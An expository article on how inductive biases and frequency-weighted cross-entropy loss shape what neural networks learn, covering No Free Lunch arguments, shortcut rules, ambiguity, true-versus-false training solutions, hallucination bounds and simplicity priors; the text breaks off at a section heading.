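# How inductive biases shape what neural networks learn from frequency-weighted training data

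## What does a frequency-weighted loss leave undecided?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train the network by collecting example inputs with the outputs they want, computing a score for how badly the network does on them, called the loss, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. The loss is usually a plain average over the examples, so a behaviour that occurs a thousand times in the data counts a thousand times as much as one that occurs once. Training on such an average is called frequency-weighted training.

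Many different rules can fit the same training examples but give different outputs for other inputs. A network's inductive biases are the factors that lead it to learn one of these rules rather than another. They come from the architecture (the layout of the network's units and connections), the procedure that adjusts the weights, and any earlier training. These biases matter in practice because developers use networks on inputs that were not in the training data.

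The procedure for adjusting the weights is almost always some form of gradient descent. It calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This repeats thousands or millions of times. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples rather than the whole dataset, so a common kind of example affects more of the steps than a rare kind does.

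### The average, regrouped

Suppose the data hold $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its recorded answer $y_i$, and suppose the network gives a probability $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Most classifiers and language models train on the cross-entropy loss, which charges the network the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded answer:

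$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The same input often occurs many times with different answers. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the case of a language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. The words "She is excellent at her role as a" may precede "doctor" in one document and "lawyer" or "mother" in others. So he collects equal inputs into groups. Write $\hat\pi(x)$ for the share of all examples that have input $x$, and $\hat p(y \mid x)$ for the share of those that have answer $y$. Then

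$$L(\theta) = \sum_x \hat\pi(x) \sum_y \hat p(y \mid x)\,\bigl(-\log q_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr).$$

This is the same number as before, with its terms reordered to show the role of frequency. The factor $\hat\pi(x)$ determines how much the network's performance on input $x$ counts, and $\hat p(y \mid x)$ determines which output on that input scores best.

"Frequency" here means a count of examples. The same literature also uses the word for the Fourier frequency of a function, which is how rapidly its output varies as its input changes. The function $\sin(50x)$ has a higher Fourier frequency than $\sin(x)$ however many training examples come from either. Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) is mostly about how much weight each example gets, but its mention of a bias of certain networks "in the frequency domain" refers to Fourier frequency.

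### The best score goes to the observed frequencies

Suppose an input occurs 100 times, with answer A 90 times and answer B 10 times. If the network gives A the probability $q$, its average penalty on this input is $-0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q)$. The slope is $-0.9/q + 0.1/(1-q)$, which is zero when $0.9(1-q) = 0.1q$, or $q = 0.9$. The penalty is lowest there, at about 0.325. It rises to 0.362 if the network gives A only 80%, and to 0.470 if it gives A 99%. The penalty grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, because the probability given to the ten B answers approaches zero.

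A developer might regard those ten B answers as mistakes in the data, but the loss doesn't depend on that judgment. A network that gives B a tenth of the time has a lower loss than one that has learned what the developer considers the right answer.

The general case follows from splitting the loss into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = H + \sum_x \hat\pi(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\hat p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr).$$

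The first part, $H$, is the entropy of the answers given the inputs, and depends only on the data. The second part contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\bigl(p(y)/q(y)\bigr)$, which measures how far the distribution $q$ is from the distribution $p$. It is never negative. (Since $\log t \le t - 1$, $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\bigl(q(y)/p(y)\bigr)$ is at most $\sum_y \bigl(q(y) - p(y)\bigr)$ over the answers that occur, which is at most zero.) It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. So the loss is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities match the observed frequencies on every input in the data.

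This requires a network flexible enough to match the answer frequencies for every input at once. Answers that never follow an input should get probability zero, but the softmax function, which turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, never produces an exact zero. Thrampoulidis shows that training can then only approach the minimum, with the weights growing forever. Knowing the minimum also doesn't tell us how close real training gets to it. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, find that networks have more trouble when more continuations are plausible, as after "the cat sat on the".

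### Inputs that are rare or absent

If an input $x$ never occurs in the training data, $\hat\pi(x) = 0$ and its term drops out of the sum, so the network's output on that input doesn't affect the training loss. Training still changes that output, because the network uses the same weights for every input, but only as a side effect of fitting other inputs. Inputs of a kind that was absent from training, or very rare in it, are called out of distribution.

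The architecture can determine outputs that the training data leave undecided. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so these networks compute functions made of straight pieces. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a ReLU network with ten units on samples of $x^2$ between −1 and 4. Its largest error inside that range was 0.27. Outside the range, a ReLU network extends its last straight piece. A line that continues from $x = 4$ with the parabola's slope at that point reaches 64 at $x = 10$, where $x^2$ is 100. The straight continuation comes from the architecture, since nothing in the samples favours it over a curved one.

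Byrd and Lipton report something similar with images. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, then showed them pictures from eight other categories, such as trucks, for which the loss had never rewarded either answer. Among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 71% on average agreed on which of the two labels to give such a picture. Agreement was not much higher on new pictures of cats and dogs, at 78%, which suggests that the starting weights affect how networks label even some ordinary test images.

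The loss does constrain what a network learns about rare inputs, but only weakly. Suppose an input makes up one example in 100,000 and always has the same answer. A network that gives that answer a probability of 50% instead of 100% adds about 0.000007 to its loss. Now suppose the input with 90 A's and 10 B's makes up a tenth of the data. Lowering the predicted probability of A from 90% to 80% there adds about 0.0037, some 500 times as much, even though the error looks far smaller.

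A network trained with a frequency-weighted loss can still learn rare examples. A model too small to fit every example, such as a straight line fitted to curved data, must make errors somewhere, and the examples' weights determine where. But a large network can often fit every training example, so it doesn't have to trade errors on some examples against errors on others. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to classify pictures of cats and dogs, reducing the weight of one class in the loss by factors of up to 256. Early in training, this strongly affected how the networks classified pictures. After enough passes through the data, the effect was indistinguishable from no weighting for most of the factors they tried. Penalizing large network parameters restored some of the effect.

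In a network of that size, frequency still changes the order of learning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small image network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Under the plain average, the network separated the two common digits from each other by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With more weight on the rare digits in the loss, it learned all the distinctions at a more even pace, by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both versions eventually reach the same solution. The effect of a rare example therefore depends a good deal on how long developers train the network and whether it is big enough to fit the exceptions.

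### Counting the functions that fit

The No Free Lunch theorems show that replacing this loss function with a cleverer one would not remove the problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Let there be $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and let a learner see the correct output for $m$ of the inputs. Each of the other $n - m$ inputs could still have any of $k$ outputs, so $k^{n-m}$ functions agree with what the learner has seen. Fixing the output of one unseen input leaves $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions, whichever value is chosen, so the count gives no reason to favour any value.

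Their example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs, so $n = k = 19$. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. What does 0 go to? There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and exactly $19^{15}$ of them send 0 to each possible value. Most people would guess $f_1(x) = x$, which gives 0. But consider

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19},$$

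where "mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. At 4, 8 and 11 the product vanishes and $f_2$ agrees with $f_1$. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves remainder 9, so $f_2(0) = 9$. The two functions in fact disagree on all sixteen unseen inputs.

Allowing only polynomials up to degree three, in the hope of excluding $f_2$, leaves the answer at 0 exactly as open as before. There are $19^4 = 130{,}321$ such polynomials, and nineteen of them fit the three observations, namely $x + c\,(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ for $c$ from 0 to 18. At 0 these take the values $9c \bmod 19$, which include each of the nineteen outputs exactly once.

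Allowing only straight lines settles the choice, because only $f_1$ fits among the 361 lines. Statistical learning theory also gives some support for using small classes, since a rule from a small class that fits the data is less likely to fit by luck. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that there are other classes of 361 functions, such as the cubics that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$, and in that class only $f_2$ fits. They concede that this class looks like cheating, because they built it after seeing the data, but they ask what makes the straight lines look any less tailored. We can't answer that from the three observations. Preferring a low degree isn't a safe general policy either, because it does very badly on a fairly simple function, the one that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten.

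When several generalizations fit the training data equally well, something other than the data has to determine which one is learned. Tom Mitchell called this "bias" in 1980, and Gordon and DesJardins quote his definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the training instances. Inductive bias has that meaning here and doesn't imply prejudice or error. A learner without an inductive bias can't do better than chance on inputs it has not seen.

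### How much the theorem proves

People sometimes take No Free Lunch to mean that all learning algorithms are equally good. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains where that reading comes from, using the example of a person who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on the previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing methods. Every method, sensible or not, makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the last. Averaged over the eight histories, each method is wrong half the time.

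But that average treats all eight histories as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has argued for this assumption and that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since under it the past carries no information about the future. The objection seems right, but it still allows the more modest lesson they draw: no method that works from data alone succeeds everywhere, so every such method must contain some bias.

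David Wolpert, who proved the original No Free Lunch theorems, argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that how well an algorithm generalises depends on how closely its preferences match the functions that actually occur in the world. Even cross-validation, which chooses between methods by testing them on held-out data, works only given some such match. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give evidence of a match in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They find that real datasets compress well, whereas nearly all datasets drawn at random would be incompressible noise, and argue that neural networks also favour simple structure. This helps explain why networks generalise at all, but it is less help to a developer who needs one particular generalisation out of several fairly simple ones.

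### Learning the bias from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner can't find out from experience alone which biases work, because this is one more learning problem and the same count applies to it. Suppose the learner has seen the complete solutions to $m$ problems and must find the function that solves problem $m+1$. A list that assigns a function to each problem is itself a function, and the next problem is an unseen input to it. Every possible solution to the new problem is consistent with the same number of such lists.

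They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day has one input, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right on those three. If the original population contained all functions in equal proportions, one survivor in nineteen gets a new input right on the fourth day, which is chance. Selection has removed the creatures that failed but has not made the rest better at new inputs. If simple functions were more common at the start, the survivors do better whenever the correct function is simple, but this advantage was already present in the initial population.

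A learner that starts with some reasonable bias can still use past problems to acquire a much sharper one, and modern AI development relies on this. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict what comes next in a very large and varied dataset (mostly text, for a language model). In fine-tuning, they continue training the same weights on a smaller, more specific dataset that shows the behaviour they want. Gradient descent then starts from weights that already encode a great deal, so pretraining becomes part of the inductive bias of fine-tuning. But pretraining data can't justify this transfer by themselves, by the counting argument, because it is also an extrapolation to assume that old patterns extend to the new task.

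### Intended rules and their rivals

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observe in *You Are What You Eat* that fine-tuning and most other current methods for making AI systems behave as people want affect what a model learns only indirectly, by shaping the training data. They call the resulting gap underspecification, meaning that models with equally low training loss can solve the task in different ways and then behave differently in new situations. The intended generalisation is the behaviour that the designers wanted the data to teach, on both new and old inputs.

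Suppose a company wants a model to reply in the language of the question, and fine-tunes it on good replies to 9,990 customer questions in English and ten in French. The rule "always reply in English" does just as well as the intended rule on the English questions. These are ambiguous examples, because both rules give the same answer. The French questions are disambiguating examples, because the rules give different answers on them. In the nineteen-number problem, 4, 8 and 11 are ambiguous between $f_1$ and $f_2$, and any other number would have distinguished them. A shortcut rule is one that, like "always reply in English", succeeds on most of the training examples but fails where it gives a different answer from the intended rule.

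We can calculate the difference from the regrouped loss. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is disambiguating, and the shortcut rule adds $\Delta$ to the loss on each of them, then the intended rule's total advantage is $\varepsilon\Delta$. Suppose a model that follows the shortcut gives a French reply 1% probability where the intended rule would give it 99%. Then $\Delta$ is about 4.6 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so the advantage is roughly 0.005. A model with spare capacity could also keep the shortcut and memorise the ten exceptions, which would reduce the advantage to zero. If the company had collected no French questions, the advantage would also have been zero, and the model's replies to its first French customer would have depended entirely on its inductive biases.

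## Do networks reproduce the frequencies in their training data?

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when a network's probabilities match the observed frequencies, but a real network has a limited number of weights and trains for a limited time. To find out how close training gets to a match, researchers build datasets with known frequencies. Their null hypothesis is perfect frequency matching, which is the result they would expect if only the counts affected the network's probabilities. A departure from it may come from an inductive bias, from incomplete learning, or from a measurement that favours one answer. Measurement mistakes of this kind have already led one researcher to withdraw several claims.

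### Inputs with many possible continuations

Zucchet and colleagues have a theory of why networks have trouble with ambiguous inputs. A language model first turns the text so far, called the context, into an embedding of $h$ numbers. A final matrix of $hd$ weights turns the embedding into $d$ scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The theory covers only this matrix. It assumes that each context has $k$ possible next tokens, each with probability $1/k$.

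One limit is storage. Suppose the matrix has to hold the right continuations for $n$ contexts whose embeddings point in random directions. A simple way to build it is to sum one term per context, which raises the scores of that context's $k$ tokens by one when its embedding is the input. But random directions in $h$ dimensions overlap slightly, so the other contexts add small errors to the scores. Each overlap has a variance of $1/h$, and any given token is on another context's list with probability $k/d$, so the errors have a total variance of about $nk/(hd)$. They stay small only while $n$ is below roughly $hd/k$, which means that a context with ten continuations takes up as much capacity as ten contexts with one each. Zucchet and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no other choice of weights for this matrix does better as $k$ grows.

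According to the theory, the embedding dimension $h$ must also be at least $2k$ to represent every possible set of $k$ equally likely tokens exactly, even if the rest of the network supplies ideal embeddings. If the embeddings may have small errors, the construction in the paper needs a larger $h$, by a factor that grows like $\log(d/k)$.

Ambiguous contexts are slower to learn as well. Gradient descent raises each token's score at a rate equal to its true probability minus its predicted probability. Early in training the predictions are close to uniform, so the gap between the scores of the right tokens and the wrong ones grows at a rate of only $1/k$. If $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the size of each step), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution starts out as

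$$D(t) \approx \log(d/k) - t/k,$$

and late in training it is about $k/t$, as long as $k$ is much smaller than $d$. At that stage a context with ten continuations has about ten times the error of a context with one.

These formulas assume that the network trains on the true probabilities. In practice it sees one sampled token at a time, and each step raises the score of whichever token happened to occur. This scatters the scores of the $k$ right tokens, which should all be equal. The variance of the scatter grows by $\eta(k-1)/k^2$ per unit of time, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the loss pulls it back at a rate of $2/k$ times its current size. The two balance at a variance of $\eta(k-1)/(2k)$. Half of that is the extra divergence that remains however long training continues:

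$$\text{noise floor} = \eta\,\frac{k-1}{4k}.$$

The floor is zero for a single continuation, $\eta/8$ for two, and never more than $\eta/4$. The paper's main text sets $\eta = 1$ in this formula, but the appendix keeps $\eta$ and derives the result for small learning rates. The floor is proportional to the learning rate, so a developer can lower it by reducing the rate towards the end of training.

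Any learner would have some of this difficulty. If a context has ten equally likely continuations, it takes about 29 occurrences on average for all of them to appear. Fifteen occurrences in the training data don't provide enough information to recover the true distribution. So when a network does badly on rare, ambiguous inputs, part of the error comes from the small sample rather than from the network's inductive biases.

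Zucchet and colleagues tested the theory on a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They counted how often each word follows each pair of words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, then generated new text from these counts alone. They therefore knew the exact next-word distribution for about 1.1 million word pairs. They trained a transformer with 4 million weights on 100 million tokens of this text. Because the continuations aren't equally likely, they measured ambiguity by the exponential of the entropy, which equals $k$ when there are $k$ equally likely continuations.

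Among word pairs that occurred equally often, the model did worse on the more ambiguous ones. It consistently gave some probability to words that never follow the pair, so its output was more random than the data. Larger embeddings helped on ambiguous pairs and barely changed the others, as the theory predicts. Training on the full distribution instead of sampled words had the same effect. More training steps helped at all levels of ambiguity. The experiments didn't show the slow early phase, presumably because even the shortest run had already passed it.

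No one knows the true next-token distribution for ordinary text, so the test on such text used the 13-billion-weight version of the language model OLMo-2 as a stand-in and measured how far the 1-billion-weight version departed from it. How common each context was had to be estimated, by counting other contexts with similar embeddings. The models again differed more on ambiguous contexts. This is weaker evidence than the TinyStories result, because the larger model has errors of its own and the frequency estimate is rough. The models also agreed closely on many rare contexts, in which the next token could be copied from earlier in the same text. Copying works however rarely a particular context has occurred.

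That exception limits how far the theory extends, because the theory treats each context as a separate item to store. Natural text has a lot of shared structure, and a network that has learned this structure can predict rare contexts accurately. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that the problem is most relevant to the small part of the distribution that even large models fail to capture, and to fine-tuning data that look very different from the pretraining data.

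### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

Training data sometimes contain both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and developers would like the network to favour the right one. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether networks do this without any signal about which answer is correct. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and trained transformers from scratch on text in which each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the data, the errors were random slips, such as simplifying $6x + 15 - 4x$ to $2x + 11$. In another, a single false rule, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$, produced all the errors for a given type of problem.

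The usual way to score such an experiment is to take the correct solution and one wrong solution and check which of them the model finds more probable. This is misleading when there are several ways to be wrong. Suppose a problem has five possible wrong answers that together make up half the data. A model that simply reproduces the frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1. The correct answer beats every rival five to one, even though the model gives truth and error equal weight overall. Adding up the wrong answers removes the illusion:

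$$\text{share of the correct answer} = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 5 \times 0.1} = 0.5.$$

In the main dataset, each problem came with only one wrong solution. A model that had memorised these wrong solutions would give 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.5 to the wrong one, so comparing the two would be fair. But a model that has learned only that half the solutions contain some error will spread the wrong half over many possible errors, and the same comparison would favour the correct solution. In both cases, the correct solution's share of the total should be 0.5. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution his error generator could have produced for each problem, 12 on average, and measured the correct solution's share against all of them together.

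| Model size (weights) | Random errors: pairwise wins for the correct solution | Random errors: share of the correct solution | One false rule: share of the correct solution | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

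The pairwise comparison suggests a strong preference for correct solutions at every model size. The total share shows a preference only in the largest model, where it is nine points above the null, compared with 37 in the pairwise comparison. In models with fewer than 86 million weights, the correct solution gets less than half of the total.

The small models may give correct answers a low share because they learned poorly, not because they prefer errors. Models of the same sizes, trained on arithmetic problems with no wrong solutions, should have given the correct answer a share of 100%. The largest gave it 99.7%, but the smallest gave it only 64.1%, with the rest going to answers that never occurred in its data. In the word-pair experiment, some of the share also went to answers that weren't in the data. A low share in a small model could also hide a slight preference for the truth.

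The 59.0% has some independent support. On a second dataset, made with a different generator, the 86-million-weight model gave correct solutions 59.4% of the time, and the effect already appeared at 12 million weights. But Krestnikov measured the 59.0% on problems from the training data. In a separate experiment with new problems, a model of that size gave correct answers only 45.5% of the time, and the share was clearly above half only in models with 418 million weights or more. Those larger models also used a newer architecture, Qwen3. A model of nearly the same size with the older architecture reached 51.2%, which is hard to distinguish from no effect, so the architecture may be part of the explanation.

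Against a single false rule, the correct solutions had no advantage at any size. The models favoured them in between 43.5% and 48.8% of problems. The share was below half mainly because the false rule gave solutions that were 0.58 tokens shorter on average. A model's probability for a whole solution is the product of its token probabilities, so a shorter solution tends to score higher. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, the share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. Real text gave a similar result. When Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently (every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo") and mixed the altered paragraphs with the originals, the models favoured the true version in slightly under half of the comparisons.

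Frequency still has a large effect. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. In a test with random errors, Krestnikov varied the number of wrong solutions per problem for the 86-million-parameter model. With one, two and four wrong solutions, matching the frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%, 33.3% and 20%, but the model gave it 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. The correct solution therefore became less probable as errors became more common, but it stayed more probable than its frequency. This gap appears to grow as errors are added, but part of the growth comes from differences in length, and Krestnikov claims only that the gap doesn't shrink.

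### Does it matter how complicated the error is?

Krestnikov hypothesised that compression explains the advantage of correct answers. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to finding a short code for the data, and a collection of unrelated errors needs a longer code than one consistent rule. If he was right, the advantage should grow as the errors become harder to compress. He tested this in two experiments, and in both the effect disappeared under the better measurement.

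In the first case, each wrong solution followed a rule chosen at random from several false ones. The correct solution won 47% of pairwise comparisons when there was one false rule and 79% when there were two. An earlier version of the paper treated this increase as its central evidence. But the correct solution's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% with one false rule to 47.8% with two. Its win rate rose because the two false answers split the remaining probability, which made each easier to beat.

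The second used a single false rule that added an offset from a fixed table to the product of two numbers. A longer table makes the rule more complicated without making it random. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the data rose from 55.6% with a one-entry table to 71.8% with a 64-entry table. Against all the answers the table could have produced, its share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over the possible offsets, which looks like a preference for the truth when the correct answer is compared with only one wrong answer.

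Krestnikov withdrew three claims as a result: that the preference for correct answers increases with the length of the description a false system needs, that consistent errors have an advantage over correct answers, and that the effect exists at every model size. The table with a single entry is also a consistent false rule, yet correct answers had an advantage over it at every size, including 62.6% in the smallest model. This is still unexplained, though the reason may be that the table corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps valid. We can safely conclude that some consistent false rules are not filtered out at all, but we don't yet know which features of a rule determine this.

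A later experiment varied whether the model could predict the error. Each problem had a fixed list of about 17 possible wrong answers, and their total share always counted the whole list. The conditions differed mainly in how the wrong answer in the training data was chosen. When the choice was random, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights gave the correct answer a share of 54.5% to 56.8%. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the choice, a pattern a model can learn, the correct answer's share was 43.1% to 44.7%. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn, the share was close to half.

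The experiment supports the claim that the predictability of errors matters more than the number of constants needed to describe them, but it doesn't show that a predictable falsehood beats the truth. Between the correct answer and the wrong answer in the data, the 474-million model still gave the correct one about 65% of the probability. The correct answer's total share was below half because the model also gave probability to other wrong answers on the list. The model may have moved towards the false system or may just have been less sure of the arithmetic, and the saved results can't separate these explanations. The random and predictable conditions also used different sets of problems.

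These results come from a single-author preprint that tested models far smaller than the ones companies deploy, mostly on synthetic mathematics. Krestnikov makes no claims about production models. Regardless of scale, though, any experiment that gives a model more ways to be wrong will make the correct answer look stronger in pairwise tests.

Scattered errors do little harm if a system always outputs its most probable answer. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and five wrong answers have 0.1 each, the system outputs the correct one. With this method, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors, and 35.5% after training with one false rule. Sampling answers according to their probabilities would remove much of this protection, because the system in the example would then be wrong half the time.

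### Facts that occur only once

A developer can, at least in principle, remove wrong solutions from the training data. But according to a theory introduced in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), a network that reproduces frequencies would still hallucinate, meaning that it would produce plausible but false statements. The theory concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from anything else it knows.

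The argument relies on an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a training sample contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people who aren't in the sample. A model that matches the source will also generate statements about such people about 20% of the time. Since their birthdays weren't in its training data, the dates it generates will be guesses among 365 possibilities, and nearly always wrong.

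Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and may decline to answer. They call a question a singleton if it occurs exactly once in the training data with a real answer. Let $s$ be the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples $N$, and let $m$ be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If the correct answers are random and independent of one another, then with a probability of at least 99%

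$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

For birthdays, $m$ is 364. With $s = 0.2$, 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, the error rate must be at least 18%. With one million examples, the correction terms are much larger, so the lower bound drops to about 8%. The bound can't be improved much for large datasets, because a learning algorithm described in the same paper would have an error rate of at most 20.1% with 100 million examples. The authors assume that the training data contain no errors, and expect real data to raise the error rate.

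The term $\delta$ measures how badly the model is calibrated. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates above a certain threshold and the share those answers have in the training distribution. When the two differ, scaling all of these probabilities up or down together to reduce the gap would lower the cross-entropy loss, so gradient descent tends to make $\delta$ small. The errors result from the same pressure to match frequencies that makes the model good at predicting text.

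This doesn't make hallucination unavoidable, despite the first paper's title. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it also fails to match the distribution of ordinary text, so its $\delta$ is large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Later training could teach a model to decline to answer. They argue that the incentives discourage this, because a test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else always rewards a guess over "I don't know". Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is the latest version of the argument, and a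 proof in its supplementary information again starts from the Good–Turing estimate.

The theory doesn't cover facts that follow from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts such facts with the publication date of the novel *The Shining*, 1977, which a model can learn only through repetition because nothing else implies it. Spelling follows rules, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, notes that spelling errors disappear as models grow. Arithmetic also follows rules, so a model can in principle get the right answer to a sum that never occurred in its data. Whether it does depends on which rule it has learned, and we can't determine that by counting singletons.

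Even for arbitrary facts, we may learn little from the bound about a particular model. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a training corpus covering the whole web may contain hardly any facts that occur only once, in which case $s$ is close to zero and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. They also point out that the titles of published articles tend to be repeated, so invented references are not statistically necessary and must have another cause. *Innovation* (2026) defines the missing mass, the probability that the source produces a statement absent from the training data, separately from the rate at which a trained model hallucinates. That rate depends on the model as well as the corpus, so two models trained on identical text could hallucinate at different rates.

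## Which functions does an architecture favour before training?

Before training, a network with random weights already computes a function, though usually not a useful one. Drawing the weights again may give a different function, and some functions appear far more often than others. The prior over functions gives the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes each function. It depends only on the architecture and how the initial weights are drawn, so it separates this source of inductive bias from those in gradient descent and the data.

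In symbols, let the weights $\theta$ come from a starting distribution $p(\theta)$, and let $f_\theta$ be the function the network computes with those weights. Then

$$P(f) = \int \mathbf{1}[f_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two functions are the same and 0 otherwise. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. Many settings of the weights give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

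A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, is small enough to work out by hand. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The input (0, 0) always gives 0, which leaves eight conceivable functions on the other three inputs. A quarter of the time both weights are negative, and the unit always outputs 0. Another quarter of the time both are positive, and it computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$". When the signs differ, the weight with the larger magnitude determines the output for (1, 1). This gives four more functions, each with probability one eighth. The other two functions, "$x_1$ and $x_2$" and "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$", never occur.

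*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports the same kind of unevenness in units with more inputs and in whole networks. If we rank the functions from most to least common, their probability falls roughly as a power of the rank.

### Boolean functions of seven inputs

A Boolean function of seven inputs takes seven zeros or ones and returns a zero or a one. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations of inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If we drew functions uniformly at random, each would have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, and we would almost certainly not see the same function twice in a hundred million draws.

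Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, drew the weights of a ten-layer network a hundred million times and recorded the function each draw produced. With ordinary settings, the probabilities were close to Zipf's law, with the function at rank $r$ having a probability of about $1/(88.7\,r)$, so the thousandth most common function would turn up about once in 89,000 draws. The common functions were also simple. A preference for functions that are simple by some stated measure is called a simplicity bias.

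The usual theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, $K(f)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints all the function's outputs. No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers substitute a compression method. Mingard and colleagues wrote the 128 outputs in a fixed order as one string and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which goes through the string from left to right and counts the new patterns. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and a string of coin flips scores close to the maximum. With this measure in place of the true $K$, the prior obeys

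$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for the network.

Such a bound comes from counting the bits needed to describe a function. Suppose a function has a prior probability of 1/1,000. At most 1,000 functions can be at least that probable, so if we list all functions from most to least probable, this one is among the first thousand, and ten bits are enough to give its place in the list. Those ten bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the architecture and the distribution of the weights, describe the function completely, so it can't be complex. In general, a function has a description of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits plus a constant, and rearranging this gives the bound with $a = 1$.

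The bound is only an upper limit, and a uniform prior also satisfies it because almost every function has a complexity close to 128 bits. Valle-Pérez and colleagues say that results of this kind show what form a map's bias will take if it has one, but don't prove that it has one. The evidence that networks have the bias comes from the sampling.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

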